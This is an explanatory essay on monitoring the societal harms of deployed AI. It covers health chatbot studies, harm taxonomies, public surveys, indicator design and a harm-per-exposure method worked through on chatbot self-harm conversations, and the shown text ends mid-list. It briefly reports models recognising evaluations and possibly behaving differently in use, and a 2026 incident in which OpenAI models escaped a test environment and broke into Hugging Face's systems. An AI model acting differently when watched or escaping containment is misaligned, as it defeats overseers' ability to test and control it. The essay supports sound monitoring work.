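# Measuring societal harms from advanced AI and detecting them automatically

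## Why deployed AI has to be watched, and what can be observed

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring AI systems, and their effects on people and institutions, after the systems are in use. Health authorities similarly keep collecting reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Most recent work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write, and operate other software.

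A general chatbot that people ask for health advice is a convenient example, partly because so many people use one this way. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week.

An *outcome* is a state of affairs that people care about in itself, such as deaths from heart attacks. An *indicator* is a defined quantity that someone measures to track an outcome, such as the average delay between a patient's first symptoms and arrival at hospital. An *incident* is a single event in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a given harm could have happened, such as the number of health conversations in a week. *Usage data* are records of the requests people and programs make to an AI system and what it does in response.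 The *base rate* is the share of all cases that contain what one is looking for, such as the share of health conversations that involve a real emergency.

Suppose bad advice seriously harmed one in a million of those 230 million people each week. Even at that low base rate, there would be 230 victims a week. Seen together, their cases would be a scandal, but they would be very hard to find among everyone else. If the number of users doubled, the number of victims would double too, even though the advice was no worse. Telling a more dangerous product from a more popular one therefore requires measuring harm per exposure.

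### What tests before release leave open

Developers test their models before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such tests valuable but limited, since most take place in controlled settings. Testers do not know who will use the system, for what, with which tools, or how other people will respond.

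People using a language model can do much worse at a task than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some worked with one of three language models. The rest, the control group, used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they chose the right course of action no more often than the control group did.

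In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Exam questions did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions matched to a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, were also poor predictors of how real users would do. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well get more information from their users, but an exam score would not show whether they do.

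Outside testers may not be testing the product that patients use. The public uses the chatbot, while researchers mostly send their questions through the developer interface, which is meant for programs, because it is faster. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models through both channels. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of replies through the chatbot and 54% through the developer interface. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. The medical content differed much less, but the difference in how often the model asks still matters if users leave out what it needs as often as Bean and colleagues found.

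The format of a question also affects how accurately models answer it. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six models judged the urgency of the same 60 cases. They were right 78.7% of the time when they answered in free text and 84.4% when they had to choose a lettered option.

Tools make a deployed product differ more from the system that was tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that an advanced system's capabilities depend on its context, its instructions, the tools it can reach and the other software around it. ChatGPT's health feature, for example, can draw on medical records that the user connects, and researchers cannot reproduce that through the developer interface. Even if a test matches the product, some faults may appear only in real use. The *International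 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example.

A chatbot's effect on medical care can also depend on the doctor, and testing the model alone cannot measure this. Chen and colleagues ran a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China, giving randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to most of its mentions of medicines, and when it discussed diagnostic tests it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients with access used it. Even so, across all patients with access, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. The changes were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input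 and largely absent among those who stressed their own authority.

Bean and colleagues recommend trials with real users before release. Such trials would catch many problems, but they are slow. Bean and colleagues did not publish their own results on 2024 models until February 2026, and Pu and colleagues finished collecting their main data one day before OpenAI released its next family of models. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models have recognised that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

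### Who holds the information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts what we can learn about AI after its release into three kinds. The table applies this scheme to health advice.

| Kind of information | Example in health advice | Who usually holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration: which products and industries run on which models | How many clinics, insurers and health apps rely on one model, and how heavily | Companies that host models | Commercial secrecy |
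| Application use: what people do with a product | How many conversations concern health, and what the chatbot replies | Companies that run the applications | Privacy; people who knowingly share their chats are not typical users |
| Impacts and incidents: what follows | Late hospital admissions, changes in prescribing, reported injuries | Hospitals, statistical offices, courts, journalists | Little trace of whether AI played a part |

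Sometimes one company has several of these roles. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application, so it can see both integration and use for its own product. In other cases, different companies have these roles. Duolingo Max, a language-learning application, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. A health app could work the same way. Its operator would know its users and the host would process their messages, but both users and operator would often expect the host not to read those messages.

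Open-weight models are harder to monitor because anyone can download and run them without the developer seeing the use. If a cloud company hosts the model, observers can at least ask that company about its use, but if a clinic runs it on its own machines, only the clinic has the records. A participant in one of NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

A government usually sees little of either integration or use. Companies hold the records and have limited incentives to share them. Figures on adoption by industry could show competitors gaps in the market. Conversation logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and promises of confidentiality to business customers can prevent it from sharing other records. Officials can ask for voluntary disclosure, but Stein and colleagues warn that they may then hear most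 from the companies that are friendliest to them. Officials also have to know enough to ask for the right information. Some laws now require companies to report. Where no such law applies, officials can use substitutes, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' AI use and collections of chats that users agreed to donate.

Impacts are more familiar to governments, which already count deaths, hospital admissions and jobs. But a death certificate does not record conversations with a chatbot. The company that has the conversation does not know what happened to the patient afterwards, and the hospital that treated the patient has never seen the conversation. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from trying to get from usage data to real insight about impacts, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts among the key unsolved challenges.

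### Incidents, diffuse harms and risks still to come

The records an investigator needs depend on the harm they are trying to detect. For example, Pu and colleagues describe a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health replies to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care while the user had a blood clot in the lungs. To judge such a claim, an investigator needs the conversation, the exact version and settings of the system, the medical record, and some idea of what the patient would otherwise have done. Public incident databases seldom have all of this. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists the system's configuration and the number of people harmed or exposed among the facts that editors often cannot obtain. Even a well-documented single case can prove only that a kind of harm happens, not how often it does.

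A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people or events that no single incident shows it. The hospital experiment illustrates the scale, whether or not its result was harmful. The share of visits with a test rose by 2.7 percentage points, or about one additional visit in 37. Neither the patient nor the doctor can know that the chatbot caused a particular test, because many patients without a chatbot also had tests. Detecting the change required comparing two large groups that were alike except for access to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients ended up better or worse off, since some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary and others may have been needed.

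More reports of individual events will not fill this gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public repositories, and warns that these repositories favour acute and legally visible events. Growing dependence on a chatbot, or slow persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. Detecting these harms requires outcome data on whole populations and some measure of who used the system and how much.

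There are no outcome data for risks that have not yet caused harm, so monitoring has to rely on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and leading indicators, which are measures that tend to change before the outcome does. Suppose the chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest, and a relative calls an ambulance anyway. The hospital's statistics will show no harm, but the conversation log would show the danger. The danger might also be visible if the chatbot urged immediate care in a smaller share of apparent emergencies after a model update. For new abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, the evidence comes even earlier, from tests of what models can do and from published research. Such early evidence is uncertain, because many warning signs are never followed by harm.

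### From drug safety to AI

Other fields have long done this kind of monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations of individual patients to a drug's effects on the whole population, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market. Disease surveillance pools case reports from many clinics, because an outbreak may look like ordinary illness to any one of them. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that accident investigation by transport safety boards has sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries.

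In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor AI. They argued that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI mostly convened experts when an issue came up. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Their programme covered both systems in use and progress in research, partly because research could give early warning of what would reach the market next.

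Whittlestone and Clark's model case was face recognition. In 2018, Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. NIST then examined more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. These audits were occasional, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results to be produced continuously. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address, and officials, caught by surprise, would write laws in a hurry. They also expected private interests to fund the measurement and shape it to suit themselves.

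They also wrote that governments would not seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could get, a limit that now looks too tight. Customer access is enough to run a face recognition system on a set of photographs, but not to measure the harm from a health chatbot, which arises in millions of private conversations and in what people do afterwards.

In a 2024 position paper, Stein and colleagues want governments to request specific figures from companies, such as the volume of use by industry and what people use an application for, and to link these to data on impacts and to specific remedies. They acknowledge drawbacks. For example, companies that must report how many abusive requests they decline may have a reason to detect fewer. The paper argues by analogy with other industries and leaves open how well the linking would work for AI.

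There has been little progress on that question. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops with more than 250 participants, and still described best practices and even common terminology as nascent. To keep their task manageable, they also left out the topics that concern outcomes, namely societal indicators and the spread of AI through the economy.

### From a chosen outcome to a response

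*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides the path from a technology to its damage into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In the health example, a company trains a model, the public gets access to it, someone asks it about chest pain, that person stays at home because of its bad advice, and their heart is permanently damaged. One can measure at any of these stages. Early measurements leave more time to act but are less certain to mean anything. Later ones capture the outcomes people care about, though by then many other causes have also affected those outcomes.

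Monitoring starts with choosing an outcome to track, such as late treatment of heart attacks, which is a judgement about values as well as evidence. The next step is to define an indicator for it, such as the delay before patients reach hospital. If the delay grows, attribution means establishing how much of the change AI caused, since ambulance shortages or a bad winter could produce the same figures. The data collected must therefore include some measure of who consulted a chatbot as well as hospital records. An alarm threshold sets the value of the indicator at which someone receives an alert. If the threshold is too low, most alerts will be false positives, cases flagged although nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, the alert will come after the damage. Finally, the person who receives the alert needs the authority to act, for example by having the developer change the model or by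 warning the public, and a reason to check the indicator again a few months later to see whether the delay has shrunk.

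## Choosing which outcomes count as harm

Data can show that companies are hiring fewer junior office workers, or that people spend more of their evenings talking to chatbots, but not whether either change is bad, which depends on what people value. Researchers disagree even about where harm begins. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University includes potential harm in its definition of AI harm, provided that it traces directly to an AI system's behaviour. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) counts only damage that has already happened. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also treats anxiety about AI as a harm, even if what people dread never happens.

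A monitoring body can take its outcomes from existing law, from experts, from surveys, or from citizens who deliberate on the matter together.

### What the law already forbids

Existing law is the easiest standard of harm to defend. Legislatures and courts have an authority that researchers lack, and they have already decided that killing, defrauding and discriminating against people are wrong. Human rights also cover some wrongs that a country's laws permit. An agency that tracks illegal outcomes also has some power to act when it finds them.

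Legal definitions of harm are not written for measurement, though. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined how recent laws define a serious AI incident. The EU's AI Act includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Before a company can check for those, someone has to list the obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in the company's data. California's SB 53 sets clear thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, but a security breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below them. A company that replaces its staff with software usually breaks no law.

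### What experts put on their lists

Experts can name harms that nobody has suffered yet, or that victims would not recognise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own (the Delphi method). They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, by late 2030 if nobody takes further measures against AI risks. These figures are averages of the experts' estimates, and nobody has checked them against real frequencies.

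There are many lists of harms, and according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) none is widely accepted. One of the most detailed belongs to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate the events in a public database of AI incidents. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 kinds of harm. The ten based on CSET's work are injury and death, lost money, damage to property, damage to infrastructure, damage to the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, violations of human and civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

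Each kind of harm has five severity levels. The table shows four of the ten older kinds, with the thresholds that the research group MIT FutureTech gave the experts in the Delphi study.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most minor violations |
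| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people | Breakdown of democratic institutions |
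| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

The levels rank events by severity but do not measure how much worse one event is than another. A disaster that kills 200 people and one that kills 900,000 are both "severe", while a loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between two levels. Comparing harms across the table's columns is harder still, since interfering in an election gets the same rating as breaking someone's leg. Mylius (2025), who built the rating tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that a level means the same thing in different columns.

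This makes averaging the ratings questionable. Giudici and colleagues therefore calculate how unevenly the ratings are distributed within each kind of harm, using an extension of the Gini index, economists' measure of income inequality. Environmental harm has one of the highest values. But a high value shows only that the ratings are concentrated, and in an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* only one incident was rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. The result may reflect how rarely anyone reports such harm more than how serious it is.

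Experts also have no special authority on values. They may know better than others how likely a privacy breach is, but not how many breaches are as bad as one death. Their lists leave out harms they did not think of or care about. The Delphi study's scale had no column for harm to animals or AI systems, and experts who had to rate risks to AI welfare in the human rights column found this difficult. Funding can also influence a list. Volunteers compiled the list in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) without company or government money, and they warn that research funded by large technology companies can play down risks.

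Rowe and colleagues tried to avoid relying on experts' categories by having a language model build a list from 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. The resulting 12 categories covered the established risks and added more specific ones. Growing complaints included grief after a company discontinued an AI companion and employers adopting AI before it was ready. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so this list also has gaps.

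### Harms to a whole society

MIT states that its scale, which rates incidents one at a time, cannot capture diffuse harms such as labour displacement. In the June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues used, 567 of 1,498 incidents were classified under malicious actors and only 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Anyone who used these counts to measure AI's overall harm would conclude that AI had barely affected the labour market.

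Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start instead with harm to society as a whole. They sort risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. In one of their six types, nobody in particular is responsible. Their real-world example of this type is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

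In a fictional example, companies automate their management and then most other jobs, because they cannot compete otherwise. Living standards rise at first. But the automated companies trade more and more with one another, less and less of what they do benefits people, and they eventually use up the farmland and water that people need. None of these steps is an event that anyone would enter in a database.

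A story like this is not evidence that the events in it will happen, and a list of risks based on accountability does not define a quantity to measure. Critch and Russell acknowledge that completeness does not by itself make a list useful, since one could also sort every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

### What people say they fear and want

Surveys are useful because they ask the people who will live with AI's effects. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries. When asked what they most wanted from AI, 19% of participants described doing better and more meaningful work, 14% personal growth or wellbeing, 14% help with organising their lives, and 11% more free time. Their most common worries were unreliable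 answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), loss of human autonomy (22%) and the decline of people's own thinking (16%). About 12% worried that AI was too restricted, and 7% mentioned existential risk.

The interviewees already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about one in forty lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Worries also varied by region. Compared with the average, North Americans more often mentioned gaps in governance, and East Asians more often mentioned the decline of thinking.

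A second study gives some idea of how well such users represent a society. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, weighted to match the population. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming mentally dependent on AI and 52% about misinformation. These percentages are not comparable with those from the interviews, because people tick more worries on a list than they bring up unprompted. Comparisons within the survey are more useful. Job loss worried 54% of those who use AI at work every day and 70% of those who do not use AI at all. The 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm on the list, yet 74% of them wanted government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of the public. A company that surveyed only its keenest users would therefore get a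 fair idea of support for government involvement but underestimate how worried people are.

Even a perfectly representative survey measures worry, which can be a poor guide to harm. About a fifth of the Americans who feared dependence on AI said that losing access to it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not fear it. Surveys also favour harms that many people can imagine happening to themselves. Just 3% of Anthropic's interviewees mentioned harm to children and other vulnerable groups, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is one of the least important harms.

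### Deliberation, and the objection from human rights

Survey respondents usually haven't studied the question they are answering. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose participants by lot, give them time and expert testimony, and ask for a joint recommendation. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's abortion law, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants ordinary people to settle hard questions of values.

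Berman and colleagues argue for something similar with AI. Their critique, cited in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), is that attempts to list every possible impact of AI treat impacts as separate items that can be traded against each other, and leave developers to make the trade-offs. They want the affected communities to lead instead. But Rowe and colleagues describe participatory methods as expensive, narrow in scope and slow compared with the spread of AI. Organisers also choose the witnesses and frame the question, which gives them a good deal of influence over the answer.

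Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that companies and governments treat risk as an objective property of AI models, which conceals that someone chose what to name, measure and address. They also argue that technical terms such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" direct attention to technical fixes and away from rights, accountability and remedies for the people harmed. One example they give is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coverage focused on a "rogue" agent, although an independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the incident.

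Gomez and colleagues' work gives a reason to classify more harms, since a harm that nobody has defined cannot be scored and so cannot set off an alarm. In their own test, they rated a case in which users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. More classification would have served the victims better, because the case reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. No category described the loss of dignity, and the scale had no rule for adding categories together.

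This argument works against anyone who would do without categories, but Domino and Weedon do not propose that. Gomez and colleagues concede Domino and Weedon's main point, writing that the choice of thresholds determines which harms get institutional attention and that easily counted harms have an advantage. A monitoring body can answer much of the objection by publishing who chose the outcomes it tracks, whom they consulted and what they left out.

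### One index or several indicators

Once a body has chosen several outcomes, it has to decide whether to combine them. Suppose that each year it scores self-harm, fraud and harm to jobs from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst. To combine the scores into an index, it multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results. In each column of the table, the harm named in the heading has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each.

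| Year | Jobs | Self-harm | Fraud | Index with most weight on jobs | Index with most weight on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 40 | 42.5 | 37.5 |

Year B is worse with the first set of weights, and year A is worse with the second. With equal weights both years score 40, although harm to jobs rose by 30 points and self-harm fell by 30. We cannot determine the right weights from the data, because they depend on how much self-harm one would accept to prevent a given loss of work.

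Economists have had the same argument about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Simon Kuznets, who led the work on the first US national accounts, warned in 1934 that national income is a poor measure of a nation's welfare. In 1990 the United Nations introduced the Human Development Index, which combines income with life expectancy and education. A commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi preferred separate indicators in its 2009 report. It compared a single number to a car gauge that adds the speed to the remaining fuel. The OECD's Better Life Index lets users set the weights themselves.

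Separate indicators are better than a single index for detecting harm. An official who sees an index rise from 35 to 42.5 still has to look up the indicators behind it, such as the jobs figure, before acting, and an index can stay flat while one of its parts gets much worse. Anyone judged by a single number also has a reason to improve the number instead of the outcome. However, an index is easier to report and forces its makers to state their weights, while separate indicators let officials draw attention to whichever one looks good.

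### Harm avoided, and who bears the rest

Counting only the harm a product causes can make a useful product look dangerous. Suppose a health chatbot's bad advice seriously harms 230 people a week, while its good advice gets 1,000 others to hospital in time. Its net harm (the harm it causes minus the harm it avoids) is -770 people a week, and banning it would leave more people worse off. Rama Elluru of SCSP, a US policy organisation, told Axios in *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023) that failing to reap AI's benefits "is actually a big harm in itself".

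Net harm is difficult to calculate because nobody reports the harms that AI prevents, such as a heart attack that did not happen. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) adds that there is no agreed list of AI's benefits to set against the many lists of harms. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, from a Singapore conference on AI, recommends establishing what conditions were like before a system's release, to tell whether harm has increased. Even a reliable net figure should not replace the gross one, because the 230 are different people from the 1,000 and the developer may be able to correct the bad advice without losing the good.

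An average can also improve while some people are worse off. If a chatbot brings 95% of heart patients to hospital ten minutes sooner and the other 5% two hours later, the average patient arrives three and a half minutes sooner, even though one patient in twenty is in much greater danger. SCAI therefore calls for costs and benefits to be broken down by sub-population. Incident data seldom allow this. According to *AI Harmonics* (2025), MIT's severity ratings do not specify which groups an incident affected, and the OECD's incident monitor records this inconsistently.

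### How well a society could cope

The same failure does more damage in some countries than in others. Gandhi and colleagues' framework measures three things about a country. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

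The researchers ran a trial on Australia, limited to cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, and found gaps in medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. They did not calculate a total score. They found it hard to say whether Australia was doing well because they had no definition of sufficient resilience and no comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only that one country is ahead of another.

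A country can be well prepared and still be badly hit, so these indicators can't replace measures of harm. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, also mention the objection that talk of resilience makes the technology seem inevitable and leaves the people it affects to adjust. They respond by applying the framework to the companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They tried it on Microsoft's public documents, looking at how the company raises or lowers everyone else's exposure, for example whether it gives customers tools to notice when an agent fails.

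## Turning an outcome into a number that can be tracked

An indicator is *valid* when it tracks the outcome it stands for. The average delay before heart attack patients reach hospital may not be a valid indicator of late treatment, because it includes only patients who arrive. If a chatbot tells people with chest pain to rest and some of them die at home, they are left out of the average, which may even fall. To include these worst cases, a health authority would also have to count deaths outside hospital.

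An indicator also needs *reliability*, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same answer. It is easier to record an arrival time reliably than to judge a chatbot's reply. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Raw percentages like these can overstate reliability when raters are looking for something rare. If two people each flag a random tenth of all conversations, they will agree on about 82% of them, mostly because neither flagged anything. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

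Most indicators also need a denominator, such as the total number of heart attacks, and a definition that stays the same from year to year. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because it keeps refining its methods. If such a figure doubled, an outsider could not tell whether the users or the detector had changed.

### More code, but not more use

An indicator can be almost perfectly reliable and still mislead. Anyone can count commits, the batches of changes that programmers record on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub programmers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended. Together they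 raised commits by 180%, but the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions packaged for users) by 30%.

Lines of code, the easiest thing to count, rose about seventeenfold. Counting releases instead would give a very different estimate of AI's effect on software, though both measurements are correct. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do. An agent can write a great deal of code, but someone has to review it and decide what to publish, and that work doesn't speed up when the code is written faster.

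Releases are only an indirect measure of the outcome, which is software that people find useful. The researchers therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never found even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not discovered them yet, and the researchers cannot tell from the data which is true. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger.

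A count of commits would be a reasonable indicator of whether reviewers are overloaded, but it is a poor indicator of what the public gains from AI. Similarly, a count of chatbot conversations would be a poor indicator of whether people's health has improved.

### Counting harm and exposure separately

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for estimating harm and exposure from public data and comparing two periods. It begins with a question in a fixed form: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject can be people, conversations, vehicles or organisations. The opportunity is whatever exposes the subject to the harm, and the risk event is the harm to count. To fill in the blanks, analysts must make choices that a phrase such as "chatbot harm" would let them avoid.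 If they count only completed suicides by teenagers, for instance, they will find few cases and leave out adults and attempts.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period. A direct count from an authoritative source is best. Failing that, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey. Where there are no usable figures, experts give a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, or if the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains, which keeps people from treating missing data as a sign that there is no harm. The final result gets the lower of the two estimates' confidence levels.

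Driverless cars show why the separation matters. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used an industry association's estimates and announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, to estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million. Reported crashes per mile therefore fell by about 42%, even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

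Comparing the two trends gives one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| Exposure falls | Receding: continue the present strategy | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

The labels describe direction, not the amount of harm. A mitigating problem can hurt more people every year if use grows faster than safety improves. A concentrating problem that hurts many people may deserve more attention than an escalating one that hurts few.

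All four estimates (harm and exposure in each of two periods) may be wrong, so the method also calculates how firmly they support a label. For each estimate, the analyst chooses an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the analyst puts a 95% chance on the true value lying between half the estimate and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random sets of four values from log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, centred on the estimates. With H for harm, E for exposure, and 1 and 2 for the two periods, it calculates for each set:

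- change in exposure = ln(E₂/E₁)
- change in harm per exposure = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

The signs of these two changes determine the label. If either change is within 0.05 of zero (roughly 5%), the set counts as unclassifiable.

The method makes one more adjustment, which can matter a lot. If harm per exposure rises in 51% of the draws and falls in 49%, its direction is unknown, yet nearly every draw would get a label. So for each of the two changes, the method takes the share of draws in which it rises, subtracts the share in which it falls, and ignores the sign. It multiplies the two results to get the total weight for the four labels, and assigns the remaining weight to "unclassifiable".

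### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example in the paper follows several lawsuits over suicides by people who had confided in chatbots. The question is how many conversations there are per calendar year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025.

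No one publishes a count of such conversations. The closest figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The rest of the calculation turns this percentage into annual totals.

| Step | 2024 | 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, worldwide | 140 million in January | 300 million in January, about 850 million in December | Published figures, joined by straight lines |
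| Weekly US users of all chatbots | About 34 million in January | About 243 million in December | 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the US; its share of web traffic to chatbots falls from about 75% to about 60% |
| Exposure: conversations about self-harm | About 4 million | About 12 million | 0.15% of users each week, one conversation each |
| Share with undesired replies | 60% | 60% until July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's tests of successive models |
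| Harm: conversations with undesired replies | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | Exposure multiplied by the share, month by month |

In December 2025, for example, 0.15% of 243 million users was about 365,000 people a week, or about 1.6 million conversations over the month. If 8% of those conversations went badly, there were about 126,000 bad conversations.

Over the whole year, harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3. Harm per exposure therefore fell to 1.7/3 of its earlier level, or roughly 0.55 using the unrounded figures. (The paper inverts this fraction as 3/1.7.) There were more bad conversations in total, but each conversation was less likely to go badly, so the label is "mitigating".

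For the simulation, Mengesha and colleagues chose uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which gave 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Nearly all of the unclassifiable share comes from the final adjustment. Without it, the same inputs give about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable. Because the uncertainty factors are rough judgements, the decimal places in these results mean little.

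The calculation rests on a long list of assumptions:

- The 0.15% measured in late 2025 also holds for every week of 2024.
- It holds for Americans as well as for ChatGPT's users worldwide, and for every other chatbot.
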